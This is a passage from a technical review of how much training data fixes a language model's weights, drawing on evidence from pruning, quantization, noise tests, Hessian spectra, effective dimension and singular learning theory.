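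### What a damaged model loses first

Average scores have a similar weakness, because a model can keep its average while losing particular abilities. Wang and Bagci tested eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 16 tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities and answering science questions. They damaged each model in seven ways. Four were random (adding noise, zeroing weights, disabling units and removing whole layers), and the other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ.

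They found that the share of its original score that a model keeps on a task is roughly

exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. At a strength of 0.5, a task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 78% of its score, while one with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%. If the type of damage decided which abilities failed first, each type would give the tasks different values of n.

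The values were similar for short answers. Within a model, task fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. Tasks also ranked similarly under compression and random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. Tasks failed earlier if the undamaged model had given the right answer only a small advantage over the best wrong one. Fragility also depended on the required form of the answer; writing an answer twice was about eight times as fragile as choosing it from a list.

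Damaged models tended to lose facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in a large public corpus, and compared the counts with how long the model could still recall the capital. The median correlation was 0.42. For science questions, where they used the frequency of the answer, it was 0.38. When the prompt contained the answer, so the model did not have to recall it, the correlation was only 0.08. Damaged models also tended to replace a capital with a more common one.

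Because the average loss can stay small despite such damage, weights that matter mainly for rare facts could be mistaken for free ones, as could the weight on the rare input in the toy model y = ax + bz. However, Wanda and SparseGPT mostly removed the same facts as random damage did, which suggests that these weights are not a separate group that pruning happens to select.

Under GPTQ, the order of failure within each model still resembled the order under random damage, but it hardly agreed between models, with a median correlation of 0.095. The pattern also did not hold reliably for long answers. On four tasks that involved reasoning, programming, following instructions or calling software functions, only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept roughly the same rank under noise and Wanda. Multi-step arithmetic problems became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models.

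Scoring can make the damage look smaller or larger than it is. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 80% to 65% has lost half of its ability. LLaMA 7B's average on the seven tests that Sun and colleagues used fell by only six points under Wanda, but if guessing would score a little over a third on those tests, the model lost nearly a quarter of its ability. Strict format rules make the damage look larger. When damaged models had to write an answer twice, 83% of the failures broke the required format, and most of those still contained the right answer. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, either correcting for guessing or comparing only tasks with the same answer format. Nine of the rankings weakened, disappeared or reversed.

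### Connections between the parts of a network

Some researchers prune the connections between a network's parts instead of its weights. Each connection has a virtual weight, which is the direct effect of one part on another, calculated by multiplying all the matrices between them. In a simple transformer, for example, each input token adds a vector to the residual stream, and each output token has a vector that converts the stream into that token's score. The inner product of the two vectors is the virtual weight from that input to that output.

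In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They estimated how much each virtual weight affected the model's predictions and removed those that affected them least first. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% by less than 0.1 nats.

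The remaining 30% still came to about 99 million virtual weights, or 34 for every parameter. Each parameter contributes to many virtual weights, so changing the parameters cannot remove just one virtual weight. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore does not mean that 70% of the parameters were free. When the researchers kept only about as many virtual weights as the network had parameters, its predictions became much worse.

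The researchers also checked whether virtual weights improved the predictions. In a random sample, 47.6% helped on average, which corresponds to about 158 million in the whole network. Many helped very little, and some of their estimated benefits were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But 90% of the benefit would come from just 2.4% of the virtual weights, and even that is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters.

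Other virtual weights made the network's predictions worse. The largest one from the token "IN" made "utions" more likely as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. The network's 331 million virtual weights depend on only 2.9 million parameters, so they cannot all vary independently, and improving one can worsen another. This suggests that few of the parameters were unused, although Turner and colleagues did not test that by removing the parameters themselves.

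## Training the same model on more text

If training text fixes a model's weights, a model trained on more text should tolerate less change to them. Researchers can test this by training models of the same size on different amounts of text, altering the trained weights, and measuring how much the loss rises.

Training on more data does not automatically make the average error more sensitive to changes in the weights. In y = ax with a true slope of 6, an error of d in the slope raises the average squared error by d² · E[x²], whether the slope was fitted to ten measurements or a million. More measurements bring the fitted slope closer to 6 but leave this sensitivity unchanged. In a neural network, sensitivity can rise only if training moves the weights to values where changing them raises the error more. That would happen if further training kept putting spare weights to use, as is assumed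 in the argument that few weights are free.

### Rounding after longer training

Later work mostly responds to a test by Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, which gave the smallest model up to about 870 tokens per parameter. They then rounded the weights with GPTQ. At every size, rounding raised the loss more if the model had trained on more text. The added loss δ closely followed the formula

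δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C a constant. The exponent of D is about a half, so four times as much text doubles the damage. Doubling the parameters while keeping the same text reduces it by about a fifth. Each bit removed multiplies it by 5.4.

Training the 30-million-parameter model on 26 billion tokens instead of 1.5 billion makes the added loss from rounding to 4 bits 4.2 times as large. Rounding to 3 bits instead of 4 multiplies this by 5.4, for a total factor of 23. For a 220-million-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens and rounded to 3 bits, the added loss is only about 12 times that of the smaller model trained on 1.5 billion tokens and rounded to 4 bits. The constant C cancels in these comparisons. Kumar and colleagues warn that the fitted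 numbers depend on the architecture and the data, and that the trends matter more.

Larger models therefore show less damage when trained on the same amount of text. This fits the idea that the same text constrains each weight less when there are more weights. But the ratio of tokens to parameters does not explain the whole effect, because doubling both still increases the damage by about 12%.

More text improves the model less and less as training goes on, but the damage from rounding its weights keeps growing. At low precision and with many tokens per parameter, more training made the rounded model worse. The damage also grew with two other rounding methods. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data compresses more information into its weights, so changing them does more harm.

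### Adding the same noise to every model

Rounding is an imperfect test because the size of the rounding errors depends on the weights. If longer training produced a few unusually large weights, the rounding steps would become coarser and rounding would do more damage, even if the loss were no more sensitive to changes in the weights than before. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights avoids this problem.

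Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, which is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model. They then added random noise to every weight, scaled to the typical size of that layer's initial weights so that the noise was equally strong for every amount of training text. At each noise level, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens.

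The perplexity of models without added noise fell as they trained on more text. The perplexity of models with added noise first fell and then rose. The stronger the noise, the less text it took before perplexity started to rise.

Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned public models to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% worse on some tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

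The paper explains the U using a network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and is trained to make their product match a target matrix. The network learns the components of the target in order of strength, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s removes s² from the error. But the weights that carry the component are then no longer close to zero, so adding noise of typical size γ to every weight adds about 2dγ²s to the error. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, this is 2s. Learning a component of strength 5 removes 25 and adds 10, so the network with noise improves. Learning a component of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so the network with noise gets worse, although the network without noise still improves.

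Here the network becomes more sensitive because weights that did nothing come into use, as predicted. But the analysis uses the average error over the entire distribution from the first step, so the increase comes only from continued training, not from more data.

Kumar and colleagues offer another mechanism, which they label speculative. If a network builds later skills out of earlier ones, damage to an early skill also harms the later skills that depend on it. Sensitivity could then rise even if the network uses no more weights than before.

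### The learning-rate objection

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during training because smaller steps let the weights settle, which reduces the loss. Both groups used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over most of the run. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, so that the final rates were equal. But a longer run still processes more text at low rates. On their schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last 18% of training, or about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest.

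Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the falling learning rate, more than the amount of text, explains why rounding a model's weights does more damage as training continues. They examined SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The damage from rounding to 4 bits increased quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

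Public models are imperfect evidence because developers may change the text and the learning rate together, as OLMo 2's developers did. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model themselves, at a constant learning rate, on up to 100 billion tokens. At several points they copied the model and finished training the copy by lowering its learning rate to zero. Rounding harmed the finished models about equally, although they had trained on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. According to Kumar and colleagues' formula, ten times as much text should have more than tripled the damage.

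They also repeated part of the earlier experiment with two learning-rate schedules. With the cosine schedule, damage grew with the amount of training text, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When the learning rate stayed constant until a final decay, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had also tested another schedule, but only on their smallest model, and it too lowered the rate gradually.

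A simple case shows why the rate might matter. Suppose the loss in one direction is a parabola with curvature h, so that its slope at a distance z from the minimum is hz. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

(1 − ηh) · z

If η is 0.1 and h is 10, a single step reaches the minimum. If h is 30, the step multiplies the distance by −2, so the weights overshoot and end up twice as far away on the other side. Training at this rate cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, or 20. Lowering the rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200.

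Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule, since language model training uses noisy steps and adjusts the step size for each weight. But their measurements fit the rule. They added noise to saved versions of five open models and computed the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B both trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their sensitivity to the noise was flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell. This test is close to the one Springer and colleagues used, so the objection probably applies to noise as well as rounding. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

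A more direct comparison keeps the text the same and changes only the learning-rate schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In the smaller model, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions was about two to three times as high when the learning rate fell as when it stayed constant. The schedule alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the one Kumar and colleagues' formula gives for four or more times as much text.

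### Does a better fit make a model more sensitive?

Lowering the learning rate also made Yano and colleagues' models fit better. Without the decay, the loss on held-out text was 0.07 higher for the smaller model and 0.13 higher for the larger one. One could therefore restate the prediction in terms of how well the weights fit the text, with the amount of text mattering only because more text usually improves the fit.

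The results of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues are also evidence against this version. Two of their models had peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 and reached a similar loss, but rounding did less damage to the one with the higher rate. Among models with similar losses, stronger weight decay also reduced the damage, though not as much as the higher learning rate did. In the runs of different lengths, more text improved the fit without making the finished models noticeably more sensitive to rounding.

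Further training can even reduce the damage that rounding does to a model. After SmolLM3's main training, its developers trained it on longer documents, which reduced the damage from rounding its weights to 3 bits. A stage meant to add reasoning skills increased the damage, and later training on instructions and preferences reduced it again. The released model is a weighted average of two of these versions, and it lost less from rounding than either of them.

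Some of the original results hold despite the objection. Rounding does more harm after the first part of training than at the beginning, even at a constant learning rate. The 160-million-parameter model also became slightly more sensitive while its learning rate was constant, and the 70-million-parameter model became more sensitive with more text under both schedules. More text may therefore fix the weights somewhat more tightly, perhaps more so in small models, which have less spare capacity. Kumar and colleagues' finding that larger models lose less from rounding when trained on the same amount of text also holds, since they used the same kind of schedule at every size. The objection concerns the cause of the sensitivity, so their measurements and those of Springer and colleagues remain good descriptions of models trained with a cosine schedule.

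The number of tokens per parameter is thus a poor guide to how tightly the data fixes the weights. It was also a poor guide to how closely runs with different seeds agreed.

### A narrow valley can still be long

Even if more text always made models more sensitive, the data could still allow more than one solution. Yano and colleagues cite a comparison of the loss to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the valley's sides as they move along its floor. When the rate falls, they settle towards the middle. Steep sides restrict movement across the valley, but the weights may still move a long way along it.

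In the model y = abx with a true slope of 6, the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same outputs. But if the average x² is 1, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 in each weight raises the average squared error by 0.13 at (2, 3) and by 0.37 at (1, 6). A network's sensitivity to noise in its weights can therefore change while its outputs and its number of free directions stay the same.

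The same is true of the two-matrix network that Springer and colleagues analysed. At the end of training, noise harms the network more than at any earlier stage, yet half of its 2d² dimensions are completely free. The product of its matrices equals the target by then, but the target fixes only that product, as with the matrices in an attention head.

Noise tests miss this freedom because random noise moves the weights in every direction at once. Springer and colleagues show that for small noise of typical size λ, the average rise in loss is

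½ · λ² · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

A hundred directions with a curvature of 1 give the same sum as one direction with a curvature of 100 and 99 flat ones. If the sum doubles, it may be because every direction became steeper or because a single one did. (For stronger noise, the loss rises faster than this formula predicts.)

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined the 25 steepest directions of their 160-million-parameter model. At a constant learning rate, only the steepest direction became steeper, and only early on. All 25 became steeper as the learning rate fell. Lowering the rate therefore constrains the weights in more than one direction, but 25 directions are too few to infer much about the other 160 million.

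Models can also diverge while their losses stay close. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one of which had its weights altered by a change of size 10⁻⁵ during training. After 200 more steps, the two had similar losses on text held back from training, but their most probable next token differed in 35.7% of cases, and 16.2% of their benchmark answers differed. These figures are not typical, because the researchers chose a particularly sensitive moment, and such moments were concentrated in certain periods of training. The effect persisted when training continued for 2,000 steps, so training to reduce the loss did not bring the two versions back to the same solution.

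## Measuring how flat the loss is around a trained model

Noise tests measure only the sum of the loss's curvatures, which doesn't show how many directions are free. Finding that out requires the individual curvatures, or some other measure of how much the weights can change without raising the loss much.

### Curvature in every direction

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It has one row and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss's slope along the row's weight changes as the column's weight changes. In the earlier example y = abx, with a true slope of 6 and an average x² of 1, the loss is (ab − 6)², apart from the noise. At a = 2 and b = 3, the first row of the Hessian is (18, 12) and the second is (12, 8).

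The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the effects of moving along them add up. In this example, the eigenvalue is 26 in the direction (3, 2) and 0 in the direction (2, −3). Moving a distance t from a minimum in a direction with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht². If the loss may rise by at most 0.01, the weights can therefore move by about 0.03 in the direction (3, 2), while the formula gives no limit in the direction (2, −3).

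The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers never write it out. They compute its product with a single vector v instead, by comparing the gradient g (the list of the loss's slopes along all the weights) at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [g(w + sv) − g(w − sv)] / 2s

where s is a small step. The Lanczos method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian again and again, and builds a small matrix from the results. As *WinQ* (2026) explains, the eigenvalues of the small matrix approximate those of the Hessian, and combining several random starts gives an estimate of the whole spectrum. The largest eigenvalues come out most accurately, while those crowded near zero blur together.

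*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises work on earlier networks, mostly image classifiers, that found a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero. That suggests a clean division between directions that the data determines and directions that it leaves free. But *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a power law in well-trained networks, including large language models. In a power-law spectrum, the eigenvalues fall steadily with rank, so there is no natural cutoff between the two kinds of direction. If they fell in inverse proportion to rank, for example, the thousandth eigenvalue would be a thousandth of the largest.

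*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated spectra for much larger models. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, measured on its own training text, some large eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum. However, these eigenvalues stood apart only when the step s was between about 0.0001 and 0.001. With much smaller or larger steps, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

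Their largest model was OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, on which they could manage only ten Lanczos steps. Ten steps give about ten points on a spectrum of 120 billion eigenvalues, far too few to show what share of them is close to zero. Some of the estimates were large and negative. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the weights were not at a minimum for the text in the test. That text was a set of short Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

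Granziol and Juarev also tested how strongly the curvature links different layers. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, they multiplied the Hessian by a random vector with and without the terms that link layers. Leaving those terms out produced an error about 94% as large as the correct product. A change in one layer can therefore partly cancel or amplify the effect of a change in another. Methods such as SparseGPT and GPTQ compensate for a change only within the same layer, so they miss any combinations of changes across layers that would barely affect the loss.

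Other researchers track only the largest eigenvalue, which *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines as the sharpness. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracks a less compute-intensive substitute through the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Sharpness matters for choosing a learning rate, but it describes only the most tightly constrained direction, not how many directions are free. It may also be a poor guide to a language model's quality. Tang and colleagues found that measures based on sharpness, which often predict how well image classifiers generalize, are nearly useless for large language models.

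### Counting the determined directions

Effective dimension turns the whole spectrum into one number. It is the sum, over all eigenvalues h, of

h / (h + z)

where z is a cutoff. An eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below z adds almost nothing. Here is the calculation for a model with five eigenvalues, at two cutoffs:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution at z = 1 | Contribution at z = 0.01 |
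|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Effective dimension | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The data determines about half of this model's directions at the looser cutoff and nearly all of them at the stricter one.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about the weights before and after seeing the data. Suppose the variance in every direction is 1/z beforehand. If the loss, summed over all the data, has curvature h in some direction, the variance in that direction falls to 1/(h + z), a reduction by a fraction h/(h + z). A hundred times as much data makes every h about a hundred times as large, which has the same effect on this fraction as lowering z from 1 to 0.01. With unlimited data, every direction with any upward curvature counts as determined.

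Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived this measure for modern networks. They trained a network to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. It had only 2,181 parameters, so they could compute every eigenvalue. The loss looked constant along the 2,000 flattest directions. When they moved the weights within the 500 flattest directions, by about half the length of the weight vector, the network still classified every point the same way. Moving them a hundredth as far in the three steepest directions visibly changed its classifications.

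For larger image classifiers, Maddox and colleagues computed only about the 100 largest eigenvalues. Among networks that fitted their training images almost perfectly, wider ones had a lower effective dimension and did better on new images. People who think most of a large network's weights are idle cite this result.

But we can't tell from 100 eigenvalues how many directions the data determines. Each contributes less than 1, so the sum stays below 100 no matter how many parameters the network has, and some of these networks had over a million. Maddox and colleagues reply that the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero and add little. But if a million of them were each a thousandth of the cutoff, together they would add about 1,000, ten times as much as the 100 largest could. The result may still show that wider networks are flatter in their steepest directions.

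The spiral network avoids this problem, but it has much less training data per parameter than a language model. Maddox and colleagues expected few determined directions partly because 1,000 data points cannot determine many more than 1,000 parameters. Language models have hundreds or thousands of training tokens per parameter, so this argument gives no useful limit on how many directions their data can determine.

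### Where curvature misleads

Rescaling changes the eigenvalues without changing what the network computes. In y = abx, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give y = 6x, but the larger eigenvalue is 26 at (2, 3) and 74 at (1, 6). With a cutoff of 50, the effective dimension is 0.34 at (2, 3) and 0.60 at (1, 6). Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks with the same parameterization, meaning the same way of writing the function in terms of weights. This restriction doesn't fully solve the problem, because two training runs of the same network could end at (2, 3) and (1, 6).

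Curvature also describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and valleys can bend. At (2, 3), the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction (2, −3). Moving straight in that direction to (3, 1.5) lowers the product to 4.5 and raises the loss to 2.25, whereas following the curve ab = 6 to (3, 2) keeps the loss at zero. The Hessian therefore underestimates how much the loss rises along the straight path, and it doesn't show where the valley goes.

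The loss doesn't have to rise the way the curvature suggests. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) moved models' weights in random directions and tested their abilities. The models performed almost identically within a certain distance, a region the paper calls a basin, and quickly lost those abilities beyond it. If the damage grew with the square of the distance, a model halfway to the basin's edge would show a quarter of the damage found at the edge. The basins were more pronounced in larger models. Part of the difference from the curvature's prediction may come from using test scores, which don't change until a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

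*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues against treating exactly flat directions as very gentle slopes. Researchers often add a small number to every eigenvalue to estimate a basin's volume from a parabola, but the estimate then depends on the number they added. The post proposes studying the set of best weights instead, including the points where the set bends or crosses itself. It still considers small eigenvalues a useful, if weaker, guide to how well a model generalizes.

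### How the volume of good weights shrinks

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures flatness by volume instead of curvature. The volume is the amount of weight space where the loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum, and the theory describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller.

In an ordinary direction with curvature h, the loss stays within the tolerance as long as ½ht² ≤ ε, so the weights can move up to √(2ε/h) either way. The available length is proportional to the square root of ε. With d such directions, the volume is proportional to

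ε^(d/2)

The curvatures affect the size of the volume but not the exponent. A completely free direction has the same length at every tolerance ε, so it adds nothing to the exponent. If the loss along a direction rises with the fourth power of the distance, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the direction adds 1/4 to the exponent.

In general, for small tolerances, the volume behaves like

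V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that has a smaller effect. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so 2λ is the number of ordinary parameters that would make the volume shrink equally fast.

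For y = abx, the loss is within the tolerance if ab lies within √ε of 6. At a given a, the allowed values of b cover a length of 2√ε/a. Adding these lengths up for a between 1 and 6 gives an area of

2√ε · ln 6 ≈ 3.6√ε

so λ is ½. For comparison, take y = ax + b, where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The weights within the tolerance form a circle around the best pair, with an area of πε, so λ is 1. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the circle to a hundredth of its area, but the strip along the curve only to a tenth. By this measure, y = abx has one effective parameter instead of two.

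In the same model, counting eigenvalues can give the wrong answer. If the true slope is 0, the loss is (ab)², and the best weights form two lines that cross where both weights are zero. At this crossing, called a singularity, every entry of the Hessian is zero, so the effective dimension is 0 at any cutoff. That wrongly implies that both weights are free, when moving both away from zero raises the loss. In a square around the crossing, with both weights between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is within the tolerance is 2√ε · (2 + ln 1/ε). So λ is still ½, and the crossing only adds the logarithm, which makes m = 2.

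A trained network may have reached only a local minimum, so researchers measure the volume only near the trained weights and call the exponent the local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet describe a low coefficient as slack in the solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the coefficient the same. The objection about rescaling therefore doesn't apply to it. For example, in y = abx, the coefficient is ½ at both (a, b) = (2, 3) and (a, b) = (1, 6).

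The theory also links volume to compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sender can transmit n data points by first describing a good enough model, with a total message length about λ log n longer than an ideal code. For an ordinary model, the extra length is ½ log n per parameter, because each parameter needs one more binary digit of precision when the data quadruples. The proof uses a loss tolerance of about 1/n. For the 6 trillion tokens on which Olmo 3 trained, that would be less than a trillionth of a nat per token, far smaller than the differences in loss between training runs.

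### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient with a random walk. The walk starts at the trained weights w* and follows the loss downhill, as in training, but each step also adds random noise. After enough steps, the probability of finding the walk at weights w is proportional to

exp(−nβ · L(w) − ½γ · |w − w*|²)

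where L is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the loss holds the walk back, and γ acts like a spring that keeps it near its starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

Without the spring, the walk spreads out in an ordinary direction until its variance is 1/(nβh), which raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ). Multiplying this increase by nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature h. In a free direction, the walk moves without raising the loss, so the direction contributes 0.

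Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. *From Global to Local* (2025) computes exact coefficients for these networks, and Urdshals and colleagues cite earlier work in which the random walk gave accurate estimates for them. No exact values are known for large transformers.

Urdshals and colleagues therefore looked for indirect support in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At various points in training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. This number rose with the estimated coefficient, so models with less slack needed finer rounding. Straight lines fitted the relation with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

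The fit is weaker evidence than this figure suggests. The researchers left some training stages out of each line. Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the critical number against the training step gives similar curves, so anything else that rose steadily might fit almost as well. In the paper's theory, the coefficient should be proportional to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the lines fit the number of levels itself. The tolerance of 0.5 is also loose because, if the unit is the usual nat, it exceeds the gap in loss between the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models.

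The pattern was less regular for other kinds of damage. When the researchers added noise in proportion to the size of each weight, models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less of it. When they added noise of the same size to every weight, the relation was more complicated, perhaps because the weights change in size during training.

The estimated coefficients are only in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters. A coefficient of 500 would correspond to 1,000 ordinary parameters, which is 0.007% of the smallest model and about 0.00001% of the largest. Taken literally, this would mean that the data leaves the parameters almost entirely free. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and compare the estimates only within one model as it trains.

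The spring may be part of the reason. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the formula for λ̂ gives half of the effective dimension, with a cutoff of γ/(nβ). Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300 and nβ to 30, so the cutoff is 10. A direction with a curvature of 0.1 then contributes about 0.005 instead of ½. The walks also lasted only 100 or 200 steps, which may have been too few to spread out in gently curved directions. The estimates would then mainly reflect the most sharply curved directions, much like a count based on the 100 largest eigenvalues.

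### Does the limit describe real networks?

The learning coefficient is defined in the limit of zero tolerance or, equivalently, unlimited data. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks may be far from this limit. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to reach it grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. A more basic problem is that almost any small change to the loss removes exact singularities.

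For example, add a tiny term to the loss of y = abx, making it (ab − 6)² + 0.000001 · (a − 2)². Now only a = 2 and b = 3 reach the minimum, so strictly speaking λ is 1. But at tolerances well above a millionth, the extra term makes no difference while a stays within 1 of 2, and the area shrinks as if λ were ½. Similarly, the true limit in a real network could be close to d/2 even if many directions were free at any tolerance that matters in practice.

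Vaintrob's main example is a network that learns to write a matrix as the product of two others. How hard this is depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The theory gives a simple answer if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. But in the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with no gap between large and small. Vaintrob reports that in that case, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong answer, even for the rate at which the volume shrinks.

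*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* answers this kind of worry by arguing that a few trillion tokens is much closer to infinity than to zero, and that physicists often succeed with theories of infinite systems. This argument doesn't help if the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of parameters, because a few trillion is tiny compared with an exponential of a billion. The biggest doubt raised in the post is whether ordinary training behaves like the Bayesian learning that the theory describes.

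Vaintrob still considers λ̂ a useful measure of how a network responds to noise of a given strength, though not an estimate of the theory's λ. In work on networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that λ̂ tracked how long a description the learned method needs, whether the network had found a general method or memorised the answers.

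### Measuring the volume directly

Measuring the volume at a fixed tolerance avoids the question of the limit. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at a network's trained weights and move in a random direction until the KL divergence from the original predictions reaches 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to calculate the volume of the region within that tolerance. They express this volume as the probability that random starting weights would fall inside the region.

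For the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, this probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. It takes about 1.2 billion bits to specify an event that unlikely, or 39 bits per parameter. That is about ten times the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found networks could memorise, and more than the 32 bits used to store an ordinary high-precision weight. Some of these bits reflect how far training has moved the weights from typical starting values, rather than how precisely the predictions fix them.

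The method also tends to underestimate the volume, and so overestimate the number of bits. Suppose that half the directions have a curvature of 1 and half have a curvature of 0.0001. The weights can move 100 times as far in the flat directions as in the steep ones. But a random direction mixes both and has a curvature of about 0.5, so nearly every distance the method measures is short. It would underestimate the typical width of the region by a factor of seven, and the volume by a factor of seven for every dimension, which is about 26 million orders of magnitude for 31 million parameters.

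Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing directions that are likely to be flat and correcting for that choice. In a network with 4,810 parameters, the full Hessian helped surprisingly little. They suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may not quite match the directions in which the region extends furthest, as in a valley that bends. Using only each weight's own curvature worked much better, though they could not explain why. No one knows how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

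Comparisons between networks may still be informative. The volume for Pythia fell quickly at first and then steadily during training, so it took more and more precision to specify a model with nearly the same predictions. All these versions came from a single run, so the fall could be due to the changing learning rate as well as to the additional text. Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers that both fitted their training images, one of which they had deliberately trained to do badly on other images. That classifier had the smaller final volume, which agrees with the idea that training tends to find solutions that generalize because they take up more of weight space. Since both classifiers fitted the training images, those images allowed at least two very different solutions.

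When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε for Pythia, the volume changed roughly in proportion to ε^(n/2), where n is the number of parameters. A model with no free directions would behave this way, but the coefficients of Urdshals and colleagues suggest that almost all directions are free in models of the same family. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference to their use of KL divergence, which is stricter than the loss, or of the starting distribution, which limits how much flat directions can add to the volume.

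The sampling may be another reason. If half of the directions were flat, a random direction would still have components along some steep ones, so the distance to the edge would still grow with the square root of the tolerance. The estimate would then follow ε^(n/2) even though the true volume followed ε^(n/4). Scherlis and Belrose suggest either using the noisy random walk to find the long directions or calculating the volume from a series of walks at different noise levels. The second would be much slower, but it could serve as a benchmark for their faster method.

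## Changing a trained model with few parameters or small steps

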